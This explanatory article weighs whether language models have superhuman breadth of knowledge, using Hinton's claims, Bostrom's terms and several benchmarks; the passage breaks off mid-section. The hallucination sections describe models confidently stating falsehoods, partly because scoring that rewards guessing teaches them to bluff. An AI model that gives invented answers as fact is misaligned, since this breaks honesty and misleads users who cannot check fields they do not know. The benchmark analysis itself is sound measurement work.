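# Breadth of knowledge as a superhuman advantage of language models

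## What does it mean to say that a language model has superhuman breadth?

Breadth of knowledge is the number of fields in which a person or model can answer questions at or near the level of a specialist. Large language models, the computer programs that produce text in reply to text in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions in medicine, law, engineering, dead languages and hundreds of other fields that no one person has mastered together. Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, hold that the models' breadth already surpasses that of every human being. This could be true even if the models reasoned worse than people.

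Suppose that, the morning after a storeroom fire, a hospital administrator describes the situation to a language model in one message and asks what to do. The fire burned foam mattresses and electrical cable. Smoke reached the ward upstairs, and the corridor sprinkler never opened. The insurer wants a statement by noon, and a television crew is waiting at the gate.

A current model can tell her that burning polyurethane foam gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide, that burning PVC cable insulation gives off hydrogen chloride, and that hydroxocobalamin is an antidote to cyanide. It can explain that building codes commonly require a fire watch (somebody who patrols the area) while the sprinklers are out of service. It can advise her to notify the insurer promptly, prevent further damage and keep the debris until an adjuster has seen it. It can also draft the statement for the families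 and the television crew. A toxicologist, a fire engineer, an insurance lawyer and a press officer could each handle a part of this, probably better than the model, but it is hard to think of one person who could handle all of it.

The most useful line in the reply might combine knowledge from several of those specialties. Suppose the press officer wants to announce that every patient on the ward has normal oxygen readings. A toxicologist, who does not write the press release, knows that an ordinary fingertip oximeter cannot tell haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide from haemoglobin carrying oxygen, so a poisoned patient can show a normal reading. The announcement could therefore be quite wrong about the patients even though it reports the readings accurately.

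### How a model comes by what it knows

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simulated neurons with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which sets how much the activity of one neuron feeds into the next. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks, explained in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that programmers write only a fairly short piece of code, which determines how the strengths change during learning. The network learns the strengths themselves, of which there may be trillions, from data.

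A language model's training data are mostly text, amounting to trillions of words. The training software feeds the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The software then computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. The penalty is about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01 and about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9. The software adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process with more text.

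Nothing in this procedure is specific to toxicology, but a network will do badly at guessing the word after "burning polyurethane foam releases carbon monoxide and hydrogen" unless its weights encode that piece of chemistry in some form. The same is true of every other subject that people write about. Developers then train the model on human judgements of its replies and on problems whose answers they can check, which teaches it to follow instructions and to work through a problem at length.

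### Terms

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its trained weights, without being given a document. *Retrieval* means fetching documents from a search engine or database and adding them to the model's input. Any large model has the antidote to cyanide in its weights, but it probably needs retrieval to correctly state a town fire code amended last spring. Many commercial chatbots use both, so a correct answer alone does not show where the information came from.

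A model may also invent a clause of the code, complete with a clause number. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*. Hallucinations are most likely in the *long tail*, the very large number of facts that written sources rarely mention.

*Integration* is the use of facts or methods from two or more fields together in one piece of reasoning, as with the oximeter and the press statement. A person or model can know both fields and still miss the connection. *Depth* is how far a mind can get on one hard problem by sustained, cumulative reasoning. It would take depth to work out over several weeks why the sprinkler never opened, using valve records and burn patterns, with each finding building on earlier ones. The mathematician Terence Tao has contrasted depth with breadth in writing about AI.

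Some of the knowledge the hospital depends on may not be written down anywhere. An experienced nurse can tell at a glance that a patient is about to get worse, without being able to explain how. This is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. *Local knowledge* covers facts about a particular time, place, person or organisation that are not widely known, such as the fact that the night staff have propped the fire door open with a chair since August.

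Whether a model is "at or near the level of a specialist" depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose a specialist in field *f* scores S(*f*) on some fair test and the model scores M(*f*). The model's breadth at threshold *t* is the number of fields in which M(*f*) ≥ *t* × S(*f*). A hypothetical model that scores 90% as high as the specialist in each of 300 fields has a breadth of 300 at *t* = 0.9 and zero at *t* = 1, so people could correctly call it an expert in everything or in nothing. A model's breadth is superhuman if no single person reaches the same count at the same threshold. The model need not know more than all people put together, or more than the best person in any given field.

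### Coverage and generality

People also use "breadth" to mean *coverage* or *generality*. Coverage is the number of separate problems a system works on at once, which depends on how many copies are running and how much computing power they have. Generality is the ability to learn any task. Both have little to do with how many fields a mind knows.

A language model on a single laptop, with no internet connection, has breadth of knowledge without either of these. It can take a question on Roman law and then one on kidney disease, but it handles them one at a time. Nor will it pick up a new trade by practising, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. (It can use instructions that the user types in, but it loses them when the conversation ends.)

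A chess engine running on ten thousand machines has wide coverage but little breadth. It can analyse ten thousand games at once, but its knowledge is limited to chess. Doubling the number of machines would double its coverage without increasing its breadth.

A healthy six-year-old has generality, in that she could grow up to be a surgeon, an interpreter or a violin maker, and might learn all three trades if she lived long enough. But she knows very little now, and she can attend to only about one thing at a time.

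A company that runs a million copies of a broad model has both breadth and coverage, which is probably why people so often confuse the two. They are worth distinguishing because they have different causes. Adding hardware increases coverage immediately, but running a million copies of a model that has never learned any Sumerian does not add that knowledge.

### Bostrom's three forms, and decisive strategic advantage

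Much of the vocabulary for comparing artificial minds with human ones comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he distinguishes three forms of it. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki has short definitions with page references to the book.

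Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* describes a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.

In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo describe a *collective superintelligence* as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that this form suits tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Adding more members or organising them better can improve the system.

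*Quality superintelligence*, a guide by Pablo and Leo, describes a *quality superintelligence* as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The guide compares this gap in intelligence to the difference between humans and other animals. Such a system could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it need not outperform them at tasks they can already do.

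Bostrom also says that the three forms of superintelligence differ in *direct reach*, since each is especially good at different kinds of task, but have the same *indirect reach*, since each could eventually bring about the others. Breadth of knowledge is not one of the three forms, and whether it should be is disputed.

The book's other term, *decisive strategic advantage*, means a level of technological and other advantages large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The actor might be a state, a company or an artificial system. The definition specifies how large the advantage must be, but not where it comes from.

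### Hinton's claim

Hinton has given several different figures for how much more language models know than a person. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported his view that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human. Within days, he raised the figure to a thousand times at the EmTech Digital conference, as Sara Brown reported for MIT Sloan. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he describes chatbots as knowing "thousands of times more than any one person". These figures shouldn't be taken as evidence of growth, because none comes with a unit of knowledge or a method of counting. They are best read as ways of saying "vastly more".

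In an interview with Scott Pelley quoted in Digital Scholarship, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Taken at face value, a thousand times as much knowledge in a hundredth of the connections would mean that a chatbot holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain. This comparison somewhat understates what the brain does, because its connections also control the body, process vision and store personal memories.

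Part of his explanation, in remarks to the BBC carried by Fortune (2023), is that digital systems can have many copies of the same weights, and the copies can share what they learn. He compared this to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it". This is a fair description of training, where copies of a network can process different parts of the data and pool the results, so that one set of weights gains breadth from all of it. The comparison fits a released chatbot much less well. The copy that answers the hospital administrator passes nothing on to the copy that is helping somebody else with a tax return, unless the company later trains on the conversation. Running more copies of a released chatbot lets it help more people at once, but doesn't by itself broaden what it knows.

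Hinton qualifies the claim. He told the BBC in 2023 that GPT-4 exceeds a person in general knowledge "by a long way", but that "in terms of reasoning, it's not as good" (the forum TechPowerUp relayed the remark). Two years later, in a CBS interview that Business Today (2025) covered, he called the same model an expert at everything, though "not a very good expert at everything". In *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he told the comedian Jon Stewart that a friend who knows a subject well is probably a bit better at it than the model but will still be impressed. In terms of the threshold above, his claim is about a value of *t* somewhat below 1.

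For CBS, he also gave GPT-4 a riddle: Sally has three brothers, and each brother has two sisters; how many sisters does Sally have? GPT-4 answered two, but the correct answer is one, because the brothers' two sisters are Sally and one other girl. GPT-4 was two years old by then, so its failure is weak evidence about later models. But in March 2026, *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) still described superhuman performance at some tasks alongside basic errors at others, such as the assertion that all odd numbers are prime. Reasoning improved quickly through 2025 and 2026, so any statement about how far depth lags behind breadth should include a date.

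Hinton may be roughly right, but he compares the model with one person. The administrator also has a search engine and specialists she can telephone, so the model's value to her depends on what it adds to those. It is also unclear how reliably a model that knows both halves of the oximeter problem will put them together, or whether breadth has led models to discoveries or better forecasts. And some of what matters in the hospital was never written down. If breadth is valuable even so, we still need to ask whether it counts as a form of superintelligence and how near it could bring anyone to a decisive strategic advantage.

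All of these depend partly on how much the models know, and no one can just look that up in the weights. In an interview on the PBS programme *Firing Line*, published in Chinese as 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), Hinton said that people write the program that tells a network how to learn, but do not really know what knowledge it has taken from the data, though they can find out something about it. In practice, people mostly do this by giving the model and human specialists the same examination.

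## How much do language models know, compared with human experts?

For several years the standard test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It appeared in September 2020, and the best models had passed 90% by 2024, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an entry on Codesota, a site that tracks AI tests. A test can hardly distinguish between leading models once they all score above 90%, so researchers have since written tests with more fields, harder questions or more obscure facts. Nobody can take the whole of any of these tests, which makes it difficult to compare models with people.

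### A test in 285 fields

*SuperGPQA* (2025) is the widest of the newer tests. It has 26,529 questions in 285 graduate-level subfields, including quantum mechanics, dance studies and veterinary medicine, with at least 50 questions in each subfield. Questions have nearly ten answer options on average, so random guessing would score about 10%. When the test launched in February 2025, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 61.82% of the questions correctly.

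That looks like a mediocre mark until one works out what a person would get. Take an excellent vet who scores 80% in veterinary medicine and guesses in the other 284 subfields. If every subfield counts equally, her average is

(80 + 284 × 10) / 285 ≈ 10.2%.

Her expertise adds about a quarter of a percentage point to her average. This calculation underestimates her a little, because an educated person can rule out some options in most subjects. If she gets 30% everywhere outside her specialty, her average is (80 + 284 × 30) / 285 ≈ 30.2%. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 62.61% with the same equal weighting. To match it, she would need 80% in about 186 subfields and 30% in the remaining 99.

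The 80 and the 30 are invented, but the conclusion barely depends on them. Even someone who scored 50% in every subject outside their own would still score well below the model. By early 2025, no single person had the model's breadth.

Whether the model is *near the specialist* in each field is much harder to say, because that depends on what specialists would score, and SuperGPQA's results only rank 51 models against one another. If specialists would get 80% in their own subfields, DeepSeek-R1 was at 78% of their level on average. If they would get 65%, it was at 96%. The lower figure is plausible, since PhD experts get 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, according to the list of tests in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. The same score could therefore mean that the model is like a middling student in every field or close to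 an expert in every field. To find out, several specialists in each of the 285 subfields would have to answer their own sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test does this for a single field.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Language models do much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, though much of the difference comes from how its makers built it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributing experts describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription. A $500,000 prize pool helped attract contributors.

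Contributors had to try each question on several leading models first, and the organisers rejected any that the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and human reviewers cut these down to the final set. Because the questions were selected this way, the models' low scores on the finished exam are unsurprising. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images.

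The exam showed that experts could still find thousands of questions with definite answers that the best models of late 2024 got wrong. A score of 8% does not mean that a model held 8% of expert knowledge, since a professor would also score close to zero on an exam made up only of questions she had already missed. Scores rose quickly afterwards. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached 25.3%, and that result is now more than a year old.

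The rise is hard to interpret as a gain in breadth, because Scale Labs says the exam is designed to test both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. A model can improve its score by getting better at proofs without learning any new zoology. A newer 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, splits its questions evenly between reasoning and knowledge, which should make it easier to tell which of the two has improved.

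### Obscure facts

SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), requires almost no reasoning. It consists of 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts. A typical question is how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra University's basketball team in 2017–18 (25). A model without a search engine has to recall the answers from its weights. GPT-4o and the model OpenAI tested from Anthropic's Claude family both scored below 50% when the benchmark was released.

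Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 questions in the set asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and checked the answers, which left 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on these, with 55.3% correct, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 51.6% and GPT-5 with 50.9%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 12.5%. With search tools, models scored nearly 100%.

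In 2025, leading models missed about half of the questions in this part of the long tail. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three earlier models had all got wrong, so, as with Humanity's Last Exam, the share missed doesn't estimate how many obscure facts a model knows. Models also have gaps in popular subjects. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tested parametric knowledge with questions that interested many users and had answers in Wikipedia, and it still found enough questions that were difficult for models to fill a benchmark.

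Most people would do terribly on SimpleQA and could not answer any of the questions above, so a model that gets half of them right is far ahead of any individual. But nearly every obscure fact has someone who knows it, such as Hofstra's basketball statistician or the town clerk in Tipacoque. On that person's own subject, the model does worse about half the time. Testing obscure facts therefore makes the model look better against any one person and worse against the relevant specialist.

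### Wrong answers

A test that counts only right answers gives zero to both a confident falsehood and an honest "I don't know". IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* covers a 2025 OpenAI study which argues that this is one reason models bluff. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the study, told IBM that a wild guess might be right, while a blank "guarantees a zero". On such a test, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than a blank.

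The results of Haas and colleagues show this effect. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 Mini, with 23.0% of questions right against 17.3%, but it also attempted far more of them, 96.5% against 40.4%. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini gave about 74 wrong answers and GPT-5 Mini about 23. There are probably few uses for which six more right answers would be worth about 50 more wrong ones.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test around this problem. It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. If a model gives *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect answers and abstains *a* times, then

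- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A guess now scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the probability of being right, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% at the launch covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. On 81% of those, it stated something false instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer.

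Only three of the 36 models at the launch had a net score above zero. Scores have risen a lot since then. According to Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in late April 2026 with a net score of 33, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a score of 44 in early September. The table breaks down the results per 100 questions for some of the models. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, and rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

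| Model | Scores from | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 launch | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 launch | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

The October scores come from a revised version of the test. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the table, if anything, understates the progress. But Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that an August change to the grading of several tests, apparently including this one, had raised scores slightly.

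A score of 68% on short-answer questions is also remarkable by a vet's standards. With no options to pick from, a person gains almost nothing by guessing. If the 42 topics were the same size, someone who knew everything about 28 of them and nothing about the rest would score 67%.

### What an unreliable memory is worth

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more of this test's questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer counts as 1 and an unnoticed wrong one as −*k*, then over 100 questions Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22*k* and Carbon scores 59 − 5*k*. The scores are equal when *k* is about one half. If an unnoticed error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which seems a modest estimate for a question about antidotes or insurance deadlines, Fable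 5.1 scores 2 and Carbon scores 44.

A reply is more likely to contain an error when it depends on several facts, as most replies that span several fields do. Excluding partly right answers, Fable 5.1 was correct on about 76% of the questions it answered, and Carbon on about 92%. If a reply depends on four such facts and the errors are independent, all four will be right about 33% of the time for Fable 5.1 and 72% of the time for Carbon. These questions are harder than most of what people ask, so error rates in everyday use should be lower, but the risk of an error still grows with each added fact.

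Unreliability also does the most damage where a model's breadth would help most, in fields the user doesn't know, and no score measures this. A toxicologist will often catch a false statement about cyanide, but she can't rely on her expertise to catch one about insurance law. The more fields she uses the model for, the smaller the share of its answers she can check from what she already knows.

A low hallucination rate is not useful by itself either. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably abstained on nearly everything. In October, Google's newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

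*Calibration* is separate from both accuracy and abstaining. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure, which would let a user decide which answers to check. Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration by having the model state its confidence in each answer. The scorer groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between confidence and the share of right answers, and combines the gaps into a root-mean-square error. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 10% of the time has an error of 80 points. GPT-4o's error was 89 points, o1's was 83 and GPT-5's was 50.

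The calibration errors reported for the earlier models probably overstate their overconfidence. The exam's makers largely kept questions that those models had answered wrongly, and such a selection would make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The filtering did not involve GPT-5, so this explanation applies less to its 50-point error. That figure dates from 2025 and is not a measure of the calibration of the October 2026 models, whose lower rates of wrong answers suggest that at least some of them have become better at recognising what they do not know.

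Tests with short questions may also overstate how much models know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* left open whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones, and HalluHard gives some reason to doubt that it does. European researchers built this test from 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, without web search, two models from late 2025 hallucinated in more than half of cases, GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 60%. Longer answers contained more claims that could be wrong.

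### Where the breadth is thin

DeepSeek-R1's scores on SuperGPQA ranged from 67% in sociology to 52% in literature and the arts. It also scored relatively low in agriculture (54%), education (55%) and history (55%), and higher in science (64%). Fewer than 1% of the literature and arts questions require calculation or formal reasoning, compared with 66% of the science questions. The low scores are therefore more likely to come from missing facts than from weak reasoning.

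Models that are good at reasoning can still know little about some subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its strongest setting, scored 62% in science and 37% in history, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45% in science and 54% in history. When every question counts equally, o3-mini leads 55% to 48%, because science, engineering and medicine supply 77% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads 53% to 48% if the 13 disciplines are weighted equally instead. This second score is a better measure of breadth, though headlines usually give the first.

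Models also differ in their strongest fields. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software engineering and the humanities, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a model by domain, although each model covers many fields.

Knowledge across languages and regions is harder to assess, because nearly all of these scores come from questions in English. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam required questions to be in English, and the SuperGPQA team translated its foreign questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that many of their sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the firm's overall index as primarily English-language, with multilingual performance measured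 separately. A model could therefore have superhuman breadth of knowledge about the English-speaking world but little knowledge of land law in northern Nigeria, or be able to answer questions about it only in English, and still score just as well on all the tests above.

### Leaked questions, faulty questions and expertise

Models learn from text on the web, so they may have seen the exam. If a model has read somewhere that Radović played 25 games, it knows that fact, and a test of recall is supposed to detect this. But if it has read the question together with the answer key, its score is weak evidence of whether it knows the thousands of similar facts outside the test.

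This does happen. *SuperGPQA* reports that several leading models reproduced the same wrong answers, with the same faulty working, that appear on certain exercise websites. A model working independently is unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same order as a website. The usual precaution is to keep part of a test secret, as Humanity's Last Exam does. On AA-Omniscience, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models in October 2026 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is reassuring, because scores on the public questions ought to be higher if developers had been training on them.

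Faulty questions are a more stubborn problem, partly because hard tests tend to accumulate them. If a question's answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong on it, and a procedure that keeps the questions models fail will tend to keep it. After several rounds of such selection, Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left, then discarded 145 (12%) because they were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. If 12% of a test's answers were wrong, a perfectly informed candidate would score only 88%. Such faults mostly make models look less knowledgeable than they are. A different risk with AA-Omniscience is that the wording of its questions might favour OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 generated and filtered them. The effect cannot have been very large, because a Claude model came first at the launch.

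A deeper objection is that answering exam questions is not expertise. Humanity's Last Exam accepts a version of this objection, saying that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers but would not by itself show that a model could do research. Whoever writes an exam question has done part of the expert's job by deciding what is worth asking. A good exam result also suggests that a person has other abilities, because someone who passes toxicology finals has usually spent years in laboratories and around poisoned patients. A model can pass the same finals without that experience, so its result is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

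This is a good reason not to call a model a toxicologist because of its exam scores. It weakens the claim about breadth much less, because that claim is only about answering questions. The vet scored 30% and the model 63% on the same kind of exam, so she would still be behind if exams inflate models' scores by ten or even twenty points. The objection does weaken the comparison with specialists, which was already uncertain.

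## How does one network come to hold so much, and does scaling keep adding to it?

A language model acquires facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, so its knowledge depends on what people have written, how often they have written it, and how many weights the network has for storing it.

### How a sentence becomes a stored fact

Each time a network trains on the fact that hydroxocobalamin is an antidote to cyanide, its weights change so that "cyanide" becomes slightly more likely after "hydroxocobalamin is an antidote to". The network learns early that the name of a poison tends to follow "antidote to", because thousands of other sentences share that pattern. But only sentences about hydroxocobalamin strengthen its link to cyanide, and the rest of the data keep changing the same weights in other ways, so the link lasts only if the fact comes up often enough.

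Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how often that is. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained networks from scratch on short biographies. A network can't work out random facts from other facts, so if it gets them right, it must have stored them. Random facts also have a known size. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The other four facts take about 31 bits, for a total of about 47 bits per person.

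The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact about 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit after 100 times. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, nearly all of them weights. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about one invented person take up about 23 parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as knowledge that a model can use to answer questions, rather than word-for-word memory. Models also memorise some passages word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that they do so more as the models get larger and as the data contain more copies of a passage.

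How much a network stores also depends on the quality of the rest of its training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, networks that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When a special token was placed in front of the useful passages, much as "wikipedia.org" might mark an encyclopaedia article, they stored half as much as without the junk. The networks learned to prioritise the marked text without explicit instruction.

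### Where the facts sit

Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites work by Geva, Dai, Meng and their colleagues suggesting that the feed-forward layers store facts. One set of weights responds to a pattern, such as "antidote" together with "hydroxocobalamin", and a second set then makes "cyanide" more likely. Researchers have traced individual facts to particular places in these layers and edited them there.

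Training probably tends to put facts in the feed-forward layers, but other layers can hold them too. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers from some of their networks, which still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 encounters with each fact.

A model can store broad knowledge without using all of its parameters in every computation. A *mixture-of-experts* model splits its feed-forward layers into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts need not correspond to human specialties. One such design used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet Allen-Zhu and Li found that its storage capacity was lower by a factor of only 1.3 than that of a comparable model that uses all of them.

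### 250 gigabytes, and the human figure

At 2 bits per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters, the size Hinton gave for the biggest chatbots, could hold 2 trillion bits of knowledge, or 250 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so it would have room for more than 140 times as much.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give the same network 450 gigabytes. They trained hundreds of small networks, many of them on random strings, and measured how much of a string a network had memorised by how many fewer bits they needed to write it down when they had the network. The two estimates may differ because storing a raw string is easier than storing a fact in a form that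 can be used to answer questions.

When Morris and colleagues used ordinary text instead, the networks memorised passages until they ran out of capacity, then kept fewer of them and learned more general patterns. Leading models are far past that point. One model they mention, with 8 billion parameters, learned from about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text, so it has to discard nearly all of the detail.

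Both figures are best treated as ceilings. They come from fairly small networks and artificial data, and a working model also needs weights for grammar and reasoning. Many obscure facts will never appear 1,000 times in training.

The usual estimate of how much an adult remembers is much lower, at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Landauer (1986) calculated it in *How Much Do People Remember?* from the rates at which people take in and lose information. Two trillion bits is 2,000 times as much, which happens to agree with Hinton's "thousands of times more".

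This agreement only weakly supports Hinton, because the two numbers measure different things. Landauer's *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988) estimates what people actually remember, while the 2 trillion bits are a capacity that a model may only partly fill with facts. The brain probably has the larger capacity. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so at one bit per synapse a brain would have at least five times the capacity of the trillion-parameter network. However, the brain is highly redundant and many of its synapses may not add to memory, according to the same page. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have much more hardware than the storage requires.

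### Why the imitator knows more than the people it imitates

A network can master 285 fields by imitating people, none of whom had mastered them all. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) explains this with a simple model in which every question is a point along a line and the true answers form a curve above it. Each person has checked the curve at a few points and guesses the rest, so they are accurate near their own experience and inaccurate elsewhere. A program that learns to predict everyone's answers will follow the vets on questions that mostly vets answer and the toxicologists on questions that mostly toxicologists answer. It can therefore be more accurate than any one person across all the questions, even if it is no better than the specialists in their own fields.

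Cunningham distinguishes several grades of "superhuman". A program is superhuman in the *strong* sense if its average error over all questions is no greater than that of the best single person. It is superhuman in the *super-strong* sense if its error is no greater than that of an imaginary panel that sends each question to whoever answers it best. The claim about breadth is close to the strong sense, which a program can reach just by combining specialties. To reach the super-strong sense, the program would need to do something more, such as fill gaps between different people's answers, start with better assumptions about the world, or use people's tacit knowledge.

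A network trained by imitation can also outperform its sources at a single skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a small network on records of online chess games whose players were rated at most 1000, and it played at a rating of about 1500. The network gives each possible move a probability that reflects how often such players would choose it. Drawing moves at random from those probabilities would reproduce the players' blunders at the same rate, but nearly always choosing the most likely move (low-temperature sampling) in effect takes a majority vote among the players.

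Suppose 40 players in 100 find the right move and the other 60 are spread across a dozen wrong ones. The average player is right 40% of the time, but a vote among all 100 picks the right move every time. Voting helps less when players make the same mistakes. A network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its data.

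Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill denoising*, and they describe two other ways a model can outperform its sources, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, but their errors were independent, and the model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real misconceptions, however, are often shared. If most laypeople believe that one fire sets off every sprinkler in a building, the majority answer will be wrong too.

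Skill selection can overcome shared mistakes, and it is probably the main source of breadth. It relies on people writing more about what they understand. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) × (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)

is positive on average over the test questions. Here *r* is the quality of an expert's answer to a question, and *g* is the share of the text on that question which the expert wrote. Whoever answers better must, on the whole, also write more. In one experiment each expert knew only 1% of the facts and tended to write about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. The condition fails on subjects where the most talkative people are the least accurate, and Cunningham suggests that conspiracy theories and pseudoscience are such subjects.

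Skill generalization is needed for questions that no expert can answer alone, because one knows half of what is needed and another knows the rest. The model did much worse on these, getting 34% right. A crude shortcut based on how often names and relations appear together got 20%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got a little over 60%. Imitation seems to produce broad knowledge more easily than the ability to combine it.

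### Larger networks know more, but newer ones of the same size do not

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, tests how far down the long tail a model's knowledge extends. It has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year in which a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li gave it to 93 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose size is therefore public. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and their scores in percentage points lay close to the line

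score = constant + 15.9 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

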